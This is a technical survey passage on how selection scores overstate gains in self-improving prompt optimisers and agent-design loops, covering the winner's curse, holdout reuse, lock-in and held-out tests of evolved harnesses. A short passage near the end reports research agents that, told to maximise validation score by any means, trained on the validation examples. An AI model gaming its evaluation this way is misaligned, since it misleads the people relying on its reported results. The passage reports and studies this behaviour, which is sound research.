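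Suppose four candidates have true gains with a standard deviation of 3 points (s = 0.03), and v is 0.06, so two similar candidates disagree on about 12% of tasks. With 16 tasks, e² is 0.06 / 16 = 0.00375 and s² is 0.0009, so σ² is 0.00465. This makes σ about 0.068 and h² about 0.19. The expected overstatement is 0.81 × 0.068 × 1.03, or 5.7 points.

| Tasks | h² | Winner's measured lead over the average candidate | Real lead | Overstatement |
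|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.19 | 7.0 points | 1.4 points | 5.7 points |
| 64 | 0.49 | 4.4 points | 2.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 256 | 0.79 | 3.5 points | 2.8 points | 0.7 points |

A larger set of tasks reduces the overstatement and leads to a better choice, since the winner's real lead doubles between 16 and 256 tasks. Writing more candidates also leads to better designs, but it increases the overstatement. With 16 tasks, increasing the number of candidates to sixteen raises the real lead from 1.4 to 2.3 points and the overstatement from 5.7 to 9.7.

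Hu and Tang checked the statistical model on runs in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' messages or solving school mathematics problems. They scored every candidate on 600 held-out tasks, then repeatedly split these tasks in two, picked each round's winner on one part and measured its lead on the other. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 tasks, the predicted share of the lead that survived differed from the observed share by 0.06 on average. The prediction was too optimistic where a few rewrites scored disastrously, which a normal distribution doesn't allow for. These runs changed only instructions. An agent with tools may behave less consistently between attempts, and to the extent that this adds to the luck in each candidate's own score, the statistical model predicts a larger winner's curse.

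Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In Hu and Tang's model, this means multiplying a candidate's measured lead over the round's average by h². With 16 tasks, a lead of 7 points shrinks to 1.4. A loop can estimate h² from its own records, although the estimate from a single run is imprecise.

### How a loop can record gains while getting worse

The formula describes the best-scoring candidate before the loop decides whether to accept it. Most loops accept it only if its measured gain is positive, a rule known as greedy acceptance. When most proposals are harmful, this rule increases the upward bias in the accepted gains, because a harmful change passes only if noise in its score makes it look like an improvement.

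Suppose a loop tests one candidate that is truly 6 points worse than the incumbent, and the standard error of the comparison is also 6 points. The error averages zero over all such tests, but the candidate passes only when the error favors it by more than 6 points, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases, the average error is 1.53 standard errors, or about 9 points. The loop therefore records an average gain of about 3 points for a change that makes the agent 6 points worse.

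Proposed changes often do harm once the easy improvements are gone. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially in question sorting. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the setting.

Hu and Tang show that in the worst case, where every candidate is equally harmful, a loop that draws fresh tasks each round will decline steadily even though every accepted change has a positive measured gain. For example, a round might have four candidates, each truly 2 points worse than the incumbent, with the same noise as in the table and no shared error. With 16 tasks, at least one candidate scores higher than the incumbent in 84% of rounds. The agent loses about 1.7 points per round, or 17 points in ten rounds, while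 the average accepted change has a measured gain of more than 5 points. With 256 tasks, the loop accepts a change in 33% of rounds and loses about 0.7 points per round. More candidates would speed up the decline because at least one would be more likely to pass by luck.

ZayxShawn observed a decline of this kind in small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts using 40 reused problems. The agents' answers varied from run to run, and no large improvement was available. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On a separate set of 120 problems, 72% to 100% of these changes brought no improvement, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points overall.

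Hu and Tang saw such a loss on the bank messages in their exploratory runs, but it did not recur when they repeated the experiment under a plan written in advance. With 16 selection tasks, four of eight runs ended below the starting instruction. The average loss was 0.6 points, within the margin of error, even though the selection score rose by 12.5 points. Loops whose selection scores rise steadily without real progress may therefore be more common than loops that get much worse.

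### Using the same tasks for many rounds

The formula assumes fresh tasks in every round, but most loops reuse the same tasks to score each new candidate. After the first round, the incumbent and the proposals based on it depend on those tasks, so their scores are no longer independent test results.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, showed how large the resulting error can be. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half of the points for training and set the other half aside as a holdout for checking. A simulated analyst picked the attributes most correlated with the label in the training half and kept those with a similar correlation in the holdout. A classifier then predicted labels by a simple vote of the remaining attributes.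 When the analyst picked 500 attributes, the classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the holdout but still 50% on new data.

The error was this large because the analyst checked each attribute on the holdout, and the classifier combined hundreds that looked slightly predictive there by chance. With 10,000 points, the standard error of an accuracy is half a point, so even the best of 10,000 unrelated classifiers would be expected to score only about 52%, 11 points below this one. A design loop can accumulate luck in a similar way, by accepting one small edit after another on the same tasks.

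In Hu and Tang's terms, the selection score overstates the improvement from each accepted change by exactly the amount that change adds to the incumbent's inflation. In their planned runs with 16 selection tasks, the inflation added since the start averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds and 13.6 points over rounds 11 to 20. Shrinking each winner's lead by h² cannot fully correct for this, because part of the accumulated error affects every candidate in a round, and therefore also the average the winner is compared with.

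Dwork and colleagues' remedy is Thresholdout, a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout. If a result on the training data is close to the result on the holdout, the program returns only the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. In the experiment with random labels, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. But the method needs a large holdout. The threshold in that experiment was 4 points, and the standard error of a single score on 50 agent tasks can be 7 points, so a check with that threshold would mostly respond to noise.

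### Designs that fit peculiarities of the tasks

A search can also produce designs that really are better on the selection set, but for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Suppose 10 of the 50 tasks in a coding benchmark come from one software project with an unusual test command. If the meta agent reads the failures and adds the command to the agent's prompt, the agent may solve those 10 tasks every time. The gain would persist in repeated runs on the same tasks but largely disappear on other projects.

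This can happen even when the optimiser doesn't read the tasks. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned the settings of a conventional classifier on samples of just 64 examples. They used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the classifier on part of a sample and tests it on the rest. Averaged over 1,000 samples, the cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the true error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps before rising, as the tuning exploited what they call "meaningless statistical peculiarities of the sample".

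More flexible classifiers were more prone to overfitting the selection score. On 13 benchmarks, Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier, one with a single scale setting for all input features and one with a separate setting for each. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could not do worse. It usually achieved the better selection score, but the simpler version had a significantly lower test error on most benchmarks. On the heart disease benchmark, the flexible version misclassified 22.8% of test cases and the simpler version 16.7%. By analogy, letting a meta agent write any Python program makes better designs possible but also gives it more ways to fit the selection tasks.

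Cawley and Talbot also explain why an unbiased score can be a poor guide for selection. To be useful, the score needs to peak near the truly best design on the sample at hand. If the score varies a lot between samples, its peak moves around, even if its average over many samples is exactly right. In their tests, settings chosen with 256 validation examples were much closer to the true optimum than those chosen with 64.

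As a precaution, Self-Harness hides some of its selection tasks from the meta agent. Hu and Tang hid all of theirs in their planned runs and took the examples of failures from a separate pool of 256 tasks. The inflation in those runs therefore can't be due to instructions written for particular selection tasks. But hiding the tasks doesn't remove the effects of selection and reuse, because the loop still uses the scores to choose what to keep.

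### Lock-in: when a lucky score blocks better designs

Selection luck may also cause a search to stall. When a loop reuses its tasks, an incumbent that scored well by luck keeps its high score, and every later candidate has to beat that score. The error in a measured gain is the candidate's score error minus the incumbent's, so the incumbent's luck makes later candidates' gains look smaller. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

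Suppose an incumbent's true accuracy is 50%, but it happened to solve 10 of the 16 selection tasks. A candidate with a true accuracy of 55% must solve at least 11 to replace it. If the candidate's successes are independent of the incumbent's, it has about a 20% chance of doing so. If the incumbent had solved 8 tasks, matching its true accuracy, the candidate would have needed only 9, and its chance would have been 56%.

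The obstacle is smaller for candidates that resemble the incumbent. A slightly edited copy will probably solve most of the same tasks, including the ones the incumbent was lucky on, so it inherits much of the incumbent's inflation. If lock-in works this way, a lucky score would favour near-copies over new ideas and so contribute to premature convergence. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's should weaken the effect, because a child can enter without outscoring any existing design, but the lucky design would still be chosen more often as a parent.

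Some of Hu and Tang's results are consistent with lock-in. With 16 tasks, changes accepted in the first round overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 the model predicted. Changes accepted later, against an incumbent already selected on the same tasks, overstated theirs by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 the model predicts for fresh tasks. A lucky incumbent would have this effect, because its inflated score reduces every later measured gain.

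It is less clear whether lock-in caused the search to miss real improvements. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out tasks, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat it on held-out tasks fell less, from 50% to 16%, so the loop may have been rejecting many better candidates. But almost all of these late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out comparison, so they may not have been real. The share that improved by more than 1.8 points on held-out tasks fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost as steeply as the selection-set share.

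In Hu and Tang's question-sorting experiment, with 64 tasks and three runs, the loop's final held-out gain was smaller when it drew new selection tasks every round (14.4 points) than when it reused the same tasks (21.3 points). New tasks should remove lock-in, since no incumbent can carry a lucky score forward, and the loop did accept about twice as many changes (33 instead of 16). A larger share of those changes was harmful (39% against 25%), although a difference of that size could be chance. The runs with new tasks also had fewer valid candidates per round, which may have contributed to the lower gain. If the result holds up, a lucky incumbent's high score can protect a loop when most proposals are harmful, because it keeps out more bad changes than good ones.

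## How large is the overstatement in loops that have been measured?

The most detailed measurements come from loops that rewrite prompts. With 16 selection tasks, the average overstatement in these loops ranges from about 5 to 27 points, depending on the method and the task, and is often larger than the real gain. It stays under 5 points with 256 selection tasks.

Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run of the main study. Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for three benchmarks: TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A model with 1.5 billion parameters worked on all three, and one with 7 billion worked on TREC, which makes four settings. Each run started from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." and lasted 20 rounds. In every round, the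 model read the current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four rewrites. The loop kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 tasks, which stayed the same throughout the run. Hu and Tang ran each combination with eight random seeds and measured true accuracy on 600 held-out tasks.

The failures the model learned from came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only how precisely the loop measured its candidates. In the exploratory runs, a larger selection set had also given the model a wider range of mistakes to learn from.

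| Setting | Inflation with 16 tasks | 64 | 256 | Held-out gain with 16 tasks | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Using 256 tasks instead of 16 reduced this gap by about 15 points in three settings. On Banking77, the reduction was 10.5 points and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

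These figures are the inflation of the final instruction's score, and part of it could come from selection sets on which the starting instruction already scored too high. In other runs from the same study with 16 tasks, loops that required a statistically significant improvement never accepted a change on Banking77 or GSM8K, so their final inflation is that of the starting instruction. It averaged 0.0 points on Banking77 and 1.7 on GSM8K. The search therefore added about 13 points of overstatement on Banking77 and 18 on GSM8K.

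### A more accurate score does not guarantee a better result

On TREC, increasing the selection set from 16 to 256 tasks reduced the inflation in selection scores and raised the held-out gain by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. The smaller model began with a held-out accuracy of about 10.5%, so the gains and inflation in the table imply that its final selection score averaged about 41% with 16 tasks and 36% with 256. Its final held-out accuracy was about 24% and 35%, respectively. Anyone choosing between these two loops by selection score would have picked the 16-task loop, which had the lower held-out accuracy.

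On GSM8K, inflation fell by 14.7 points, but the held-out gain rose by only 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.2. On Banking77, no set size produced a gain. A precise score helps a loop choose among the rewrites it has, but on Banking77 the small model wrote hardly any good ones. In a run where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out tasks, none of the model's first rewrites beat the starting sentence, and only 4% of later rewrites beat the incumbent.

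The GSM8K result is less certain than the TREC result. The same instruction can produce different answers when the server groups its requests differently, and up to 9.8% of the GSM8K answers switched between correct and incorrect from one run to another because of this. Hu and Tang scored the final instructions three more times and got nearly the same difference between set sizes (1.8 points), so this noise does not explain the missing improvement. But with eight runs per size, the study could have missed a benefit of a few points.

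Most rewrites after the first round did not help, and using a stronger model to write them hardly changed this. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the instructions for the 1.5B model, 9% of later rewrites helped on TREC and 20% on the two other benchmarks. The larger model's first rewrites were better, and the held-out gain on TREC rose to 26–33 points, but with 16 selection tasks the final score was inflated by 22 points.

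### Starting from a competent instruction

Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, which again rewrote its own instructions. Starting from the one-sentence instructions, it gained 37 to 39 points on TREC and 13 to 15 on Banking77, whatever the size of the selection set. The first round produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, so the other 19 rounds added almost nothing on average.

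A one-sentence starting instruction is unusually easy to improve, so Hu and Tang also restarted the loop from the final instruction of an earlier run, which solved 63.5% of held-out tasks on TREC and 65.0% on Banking77. After the restart, only 5% of the TREC rewrites helped, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 14 points. On Banking77, 45% helped, but only 5% by more than two points. The gains below are averages over their four planned runs.

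| Task | Selection tasks | Gain on selection set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Across eight runs with 16 tasks, the selection score for the TREC instruction rose by an average of 14.8 points, while the held-out score fell by an average of 1.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7. None of the measured gain carried over to the held-out test. The results varied too much between runs to show that the loop made the instruction worse.

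Hu and Tang added the last four of those eight runs after seeing the first four, and during the study they switched from the planned measure, inflation, to overstatement. Inflation is a poor measure here because the starting instruction's own score varies widely from one set of 16 tasks to the next. In the planned runs, inflation fell by 9.4 and 2.8 points between 16 and 256 tasks, and neither drop was significant. Overstatement fell by 13.6 and 12.5 points in those runs, and by 16.2 and 7.5 in the four later ones. The direction is consistent, but the exact sizes are based on few runs and a measure chosen late.

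### GEPA and MIPROv2

The loops described so far keep a single incumbent. Hu and Tang also measured two widely used prompt optimisers that choose from a larger set of candidates. GEPA, which rewrites prompts after reading failed runs, returns the candidate with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions at the start and uses earlier scores to decide which to test next. In both cases, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions, with five runs per condition.

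Hu and Tang compared GEPA runs after 1,000 metric calls. A metric call runs one program on one task and scores the answer. Each cell shows the validation gain, then the held-out gain.

| Task | 16 validation tasks | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 / 19.2 | 24.4 / 19.3 | 15.9 / 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 / 1.2 | 7.5 / 2.4 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 / −0.9 | 3.4 / −0.8 | 1.0 / −0.4 |

On TREC with 16 validation tasks, half of the apparent gain was real, while on Banking77 almost none was. On GSM8K, where the model already solved 95% of the problems, a program scored six points higher than the original on validation but was slightly worse.

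Unlike the simpler loop on TREC, GEPA did not find better programs with a larger validation set, probably because testing each candidate used more of its budget. A larger set makes the choice between candidates more reliable but leaves fewer to choose from. A full test uses one metric call per task, so a budget of 1,000 calls allows three full tests on 256 tasks, with some calls left over for trying out rewrites on a few training tasks, or up to 62 full tests on 16 tasks. In the actual runs, GEPA with 256 tasks found about three candidates and requested a tenth as many rewrites from the larger model as GEPA with 16 tasks.

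The two effects roughly cancelled. On TREC with 16 tasks, GEPA's pool contained a program that scored 4.9 points higher on the held-out tasks than the one it returned. With 256 tasks, the gap was 0.2 points. Hu and Tang call the 4.9-point gap a lower bound because they scored only a quarter of that pool. But the gap is also based on the best of a dozen noisy held-out scores, so the winner's curse inflates it.

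A longer search did not clearly favor either 16 or 256 validation tasks. After 2,250 calls, the pool held 91 programs with 16 tasks and 9 with 256. The held-out gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 tasks and 19.0 with 256. On Banking77 it was 3.7 and 0.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The validation scores overstated the gain by more than they had after the shorter search. With 16 tasks, they showed a gain of 45.0 points on TREC, 26.5 more than the held-out gain.

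When GEPA started from its own best earlier program and used 16 validation tasks, the apparent gain was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. With 256 tasks, the apparent gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. The smaller set therefore overstated the gains far more, but there is no sign that it led to a worse program.

MIPROv2 separates measurement from search more cleanly, because it tested nearly identical lists of instructions with both set sizes. On TREC, the instruction chosen with 256 tasks gained 11.4 held-out points, and the one chosen with 16 gained 5.8. The larger set did better in all five pairs of runs. The validation gains were almost the same, at 12.1 and 11.2 points, even though one held-out gain was about twice the other. On Banking77, the instructions chosen with 16 tasks scored 1.6 held-out points below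 the starting instruction, although their validation scores had risen by 5.0. A set of 16 tasks allows only 17 different scores, and in three of the ten small-set runs, between six and nine instructions tied for first. MIPROv2 kept the first one, which was the starting instruction.

The better choice on TREC required many more task runs, because MIPROv2 scored instructions in 24 trials, which takes 384 runs with 16 tasks and 6,144 with 256. Extra selection tasks clearly helped when Hu and Tang added them without reducing the search, but the benefit disappeared when the tasks had to come out of a fixed budget, as in GEPA.

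These measurements concern the score a user sees while the optimiser is running, which is often the only one available to someone with no other labelled tasks. They don't show that GEPA's published gains are inflated. Agrawal and colleagues used validation scores to choose the final prompts but reported results on separate test sets.

### Agents that write machine-learning code

A related gap has appeared in agents that search over programs for training machine-learning models. MLE-bench tests these agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. The agent never sees the test labels, so it estimates each program's quality on data held back from training. Its score on the test data determines whether it would have won a medal.

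Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, followed one such agent, AIDE, through 24-hour searches on 22 competitions. Its medal rate kept rising when judged by validation scores, but levelled off and then fell slightly when judged by test scores.

A further experiment in the same study measured how much access to test scores, which a real competitor could not see, would have helped. Four agents based on DeepSeek R1 searched once with validation scores and once with test scores. Using test scores throughout raised the medal rate by 9.4 to 16.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Using them only to pick the final program, after a normal search, raised it by 9 to 13 points. For the two agents with the more exploratory search methods, picking the final program by test score gave the whole benefit, because their normal searches had already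 produced programs good enough for a medal but the agents had submitted others.

These figures measure medals lost through poor choices of program, not overstatement in the sense used for the prompt loops, and a small difference in accuracy can decide a medal. They are also upper limits on what better selection could recover, because the program with the best test score probably got there partly by luck on the test data, and no practical selection rule could predict that luck.

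Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, treats the gap as one of three bottlenecks for research agents and attributes it instead to the way programs were scored. In the earlier systems, each program split the data and measured its own score, so a program could rank first because its split was easy or because a bug produced a perfect score. In AIRA2, a separate program does the scoring, always on the same data and with the labels hidden from the agent. AIRA2 uses 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final program.

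The comparison used Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 competitions, with about three runs on each. Results are given as percentile rank, the position the agent would have reached on the competition's leaderboard, with 100 at the top.

| Version | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score their own programs | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The differences calculated from these averages are 15.0 and 19.7 points, but the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. With either set of figures, only the system with fixed evaluation kept improving after the first day.

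Choosing the final program on fresh data made only a marginal difference, though it should have helped noticeably if the agents had been overfitting the data that guided the search. Test results kept improving even when the same data was used to guide the search and choose the final program. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation had caused the earlier decline. Their experiment fixed the split, hid the labels and moved the scoring outside the agent all at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. But their explanation is plausible, because when every candidate is scored on the same data, none can score higher just by getting an easier split.

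The gap can almost vanish when the validation set is fixed and large. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested Claude-based research agents on eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Validation and held-out results stayed close on all eight, although some searches ran for several hundred iterations. In a stricter version, the agent learned only whether each new model beat the best one so far. Its final models were at least as good as those from the first version, and validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points on the five classification tasks.

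The strict version comes with a mathematical guarantee. The agent's choices depend on the validation data only through a string of yes-or-no answers, so it can end up with only as many different models as there are possible strings. If N is that number, n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong, then with probability 1 − δ:

error of the validation score ≤ √( ln(2N / δ) / 2n )

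With 50 submissions, about 14 million possible strings end in a seventh improvement. Bertran and colleagues divided a total risk of 5% equally among seven improvements. With 5,000 validation examples, the smallest number they used for classification, the formula limits the error to 4.7 points. This limit depends heavily on the number of examples. The same calculation gives 21 points for 256 examples and 83 for 16, so the guarantee is nearly worthless at the sizes common in agent design. These limits describe the worst case, and real errors are usually much smaller.

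The same research agents did overfit when they could read the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score by any means. Some then trained their models on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. In agent design, the closest equivalent is a meta agent that reads the selection tasks and writes their answers into the prompt.

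### How far these measurements apply to agent designers

None of these experiments measured a search over agent designs. Hu and Tang studied instructions, which the model had to keep under 120 words in their own loops. The largest model that wrote instructions had 27 billion parameters, and none of the tasks required tools or a long series of actions. The machine-learning agents used tools, but the candidates they produced were training programs, usually scored on far more examples than an agent designer can practically use.

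Agent designers tend to use selection sets closer in size to those of the prompt loops: 20 puzzles in the ARC search by Hu, Lu and Clune, 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in SICA, and up to 60 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In Hu and Tang's planned runs, where Qwen2.5 models wrote their own instructions, final scores were inflated by 5 to 12 points with 64 tasks. The figure for agents could be higher if their results vary more between attempts, or lower if changes to tools and control code differ more in real quality than rewordings of an instruction do.

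## Do evolved agent designs work better on unseen tasks?

Several studies have tested complete agent designs, not just prompts, on held-out tasks, with results ranging from no gain to a tripled score. Designs that evolve from a crude agent usually keep most of their gain on new tasks from the same benchmark. When the starting agent already solves most of its tasks, the gain is usually a few points or nothing, and the evolved design sometimes does worse than the original on a different benchmark.

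### No gain on Terminal-Bench

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. Wang and colleagues objected that earlier studies reported final scores on the same benchmarks they had used to search for harnesses. For example, *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) evolved its harness on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, leaving none for a test. Wang and colleagues tested that method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, and split the 89 tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the final harness and 34 for the test. The starting harness gave the model only a command shell.

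| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 | −1.4 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 | 0.0 |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to severe overfitting, but their other results suggest that the search found little improvement of any kind. When they evolved and scored harnesses on all 89 tasks, the evolved harness solved 69.7% in a single attempt and the starting harness 67.6%. A badly overfitted design would have gained much more than two points on the tasks used to select it. The gain is also within the noise, since two measurements of the unchanged starting harness with GPT-5.4 mini differed by more than that (59.4% and 56.9%).

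Some edits record the fix for one particular task, such as how to count the tokens in a certain dataset. These edits come from a variant that rewrites the harness for a single task, where memorising is useful. In the search across many tasks, the meta agent mostly wrote sensible general rules, such as producing output early and copying fragile files before changing them, but these rules didn't help with the hardest tasks.

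The test is too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 34 tasks and two runs, each score is based on 68 attempts, so the changes of +1.2 and −1.4 points each equal about one attempt. If two harnesses get different results on a fifth of the attempts, the standard error of their difference is about 5 points for one model and 3 points for the average of three models. A true average gain of three or four points would be easy to miss, though a gain of ten would probably have shown up.

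The search also lasted only five rounds, ran each harness once per task, and picked the winner on 10 validation tasks, so a single task changed the score by 10 percentage points. Ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6 did no better, ending at 63.0%. Other evolution methods might have done better, but Wang and colleagues tested only this one.

### Five attempts or one better design

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the same computing budget would solve more tasks without redesigning the harness. They used parallel sampling, in which the model tries each task five times with the starting harness and the task's unit tests identify a correct solution if there is one. Averaged over the three models, parallel sampling solved 82.0% of the 89 tasks, compared with 69.7% for the harness evolved over five rounds of search with access to the same tests.

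The first figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, while the second allows only one attempt. During evolution, the agent also made five attempts at each task, one per round, and solved 79.0% of the tasks at least once. The remaining three-point gap comes mainly from GPT-5.4 mini, with which sampling solved 74.1% of the tasks and the evolving harness solved 64.6%. With GPT-5.4, the evolving harness did slightly better, solving 89.3% compared with 87.1% for sampling.

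Sampling with tests also requires the right tests and five attempts for every new task. Someone who wants a bug fixed seldom has a hidden test that recognises the correct fix. A reusable design is meant for people without such tests, and because the search happens only once, later tasks need just one attempt. The 12-point gap is therefore not evidence against using evolution to find a reusable design. It is a reason for caution about studies that evolve a harness on some tasks and count every task solved along the way, since five plain attempts would have solved about as many.

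A fairer comparison for new tasks is sampling without tests, where the model generates five solutions and chooses one. This raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while a harness that evolved without tests scored 67.4%. Users can apply this sampling to any task, at five times the cost or slightly more.

### Rewriting the harness during a game

The same researchers found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 25 public puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with a human. With a fixed harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1. When the agents could rewrite their memory, skills and tools while playing, they scored 77.5 and 38.2 with the same limit of 2,000 actions.

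Part of this gain came from memory, which the researchers had removed from the fixed harness. Restoring it raised the scores to 59.3 and 25.9, and the rest of the gain came from letting the model write skills and tools. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols on the screen and was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one to compare symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished the game in 256 actions.

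These results show adaptation to individual games. The agent started every game with the same harness, changed it during play, and was scored on that game. Wang and colleagues did not test a rewritten harness on another game, and a tool for one game's symbols would probably be useless in the next. The results do show some generalisation within a game, because a tool written on an early level has to work on later, harder ones.

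On five simulation games from the EdgeBench benchmark, periodically rewriting the harness during 12-hour runs raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. The runs started from Claude Code and Codex, which their developers had already refined extensively, so rewriting can help even a good harness if the task is unfamiliar enough.

### Large gains from weak starting agents

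The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor Hyperagents are the best-known searches with a larger follow-up test. Both used 50 Polyglot tasks to guide the search, then tested the starting agent and the best evolved agent on the full benchmark of 225 tasks. Because the full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, the last column of the table estimates the scores on the other 175. The estimate assumes that each agent solved as many of the 50 in the full run as it had during the search.

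| System | 50 selection tasks | Full benchmark | Other 175 tasks (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, one search | 14.0 → 38.0 (+24.0) | 14.2 → 30.7 (+16.5) | 14.3 → 28.6 (+14.3) |
| Hyperagents, median of five searches | 14.0 → 34.0 (+20.0) | 8.4 → 26.7 (+18.3) | 6.9 → 24.6 (+17.7) |

By this estimate, the gains measured on the selection tasks were too high by about 10 points for the Darwin Gödel Machine and about 2 points for Hyperagents. The real gains were still large, with the Darwin Gödel Machine doubling its score and Hyperagents more than tripling its score. The Hyperagents result is more reliable because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues repeated the search five times. The 95% interval for the evolved agents on the full benchmark is 23.1% to 28.0%, well above the starting score of 8.4%.

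*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) kept the test tasks strictly separate. Five models each served as the meta agent in three coding tools, improving small, untuned harnesses for four benchmarks. The meta agent could read full records from a development set but saw only total scores from a validation set, and an outside server ran the final harness on hidden test tasks. One of the four starting harnesses was a stub that could not work. The average test score over three searches rose in all 45 combinations of model, tool and benchmark that began with a working harness, although in the weakest cases by no more than the margin of error.

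Their results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differ from those of Wang and colleagues. The starting harness solved 24.1% of the 36 test tasks, and the best combination, with Claude Opus 5 as the meta agent, raised this to about 45%. But OpenCode, an existing harness that anyone can download, solved 60.7% of the same tasks with the same model, so the improvement, though real, was of little practical use. On two benchmarks that involve searching through documents, the best evolved harnesses did outscore all five existing ones.

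*Raven* (2026) reports further positive results from a system called HarnessBank. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, its evolved harnesses raised held-out scores on all seven benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.

An evolved design can score higher on held-out tests without being more efficient. In one search on questions about office documents, Claude Opus 5's last three edits only raised the number of parallel attempts at each question from three to six. The Darwin Gödel Machine also added a step that makes several attempts and has a model pick the best. So some of the benefit of evolved designs may come from repeated sampling, which Wang and colleagues used as a rival method.

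### Agents built from almost nothing

*ADIAS* provides the most careful held-out comparison between agent designers. Its system starts with a single model call and has ten rounds to develop it into an agent for multi-step tasks. It keeps a list of recurring failures, along with the evidence for each and the repairs already tried. It uses this list to choose what to fix next and which earlier design to start from. The paper compares the final agent with the strongest rival on three benchmarks. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference by resampling the test tasks 10,000 times, using the same tasks for both agents each time.

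| Benchmark | Strongest rival | Rival | ADIAS | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service for a shop | Handcrafted agent | 68.7 | 81.7 | 13.0 (4.4 to 21.7) |
| Household tasks in text form | Agentic Harness Engineering | 78.4 | 94.0 | 15.7 (9.0 to 23.1) |
| Crafting game | Hyperagents | 76.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 (7.0 to 24.0) |

All three intervals lie above zero, so luck with the test tasks is unlikely to explain the leads. However, the intervals don't account for variation between searches. On the household tasks, three complete searches with ADIAS averaged 93.3% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which suggests that the lead there is stable. Three searches with Meta-Harness averaged 54.7% with a standard deviation of 19.2 points.

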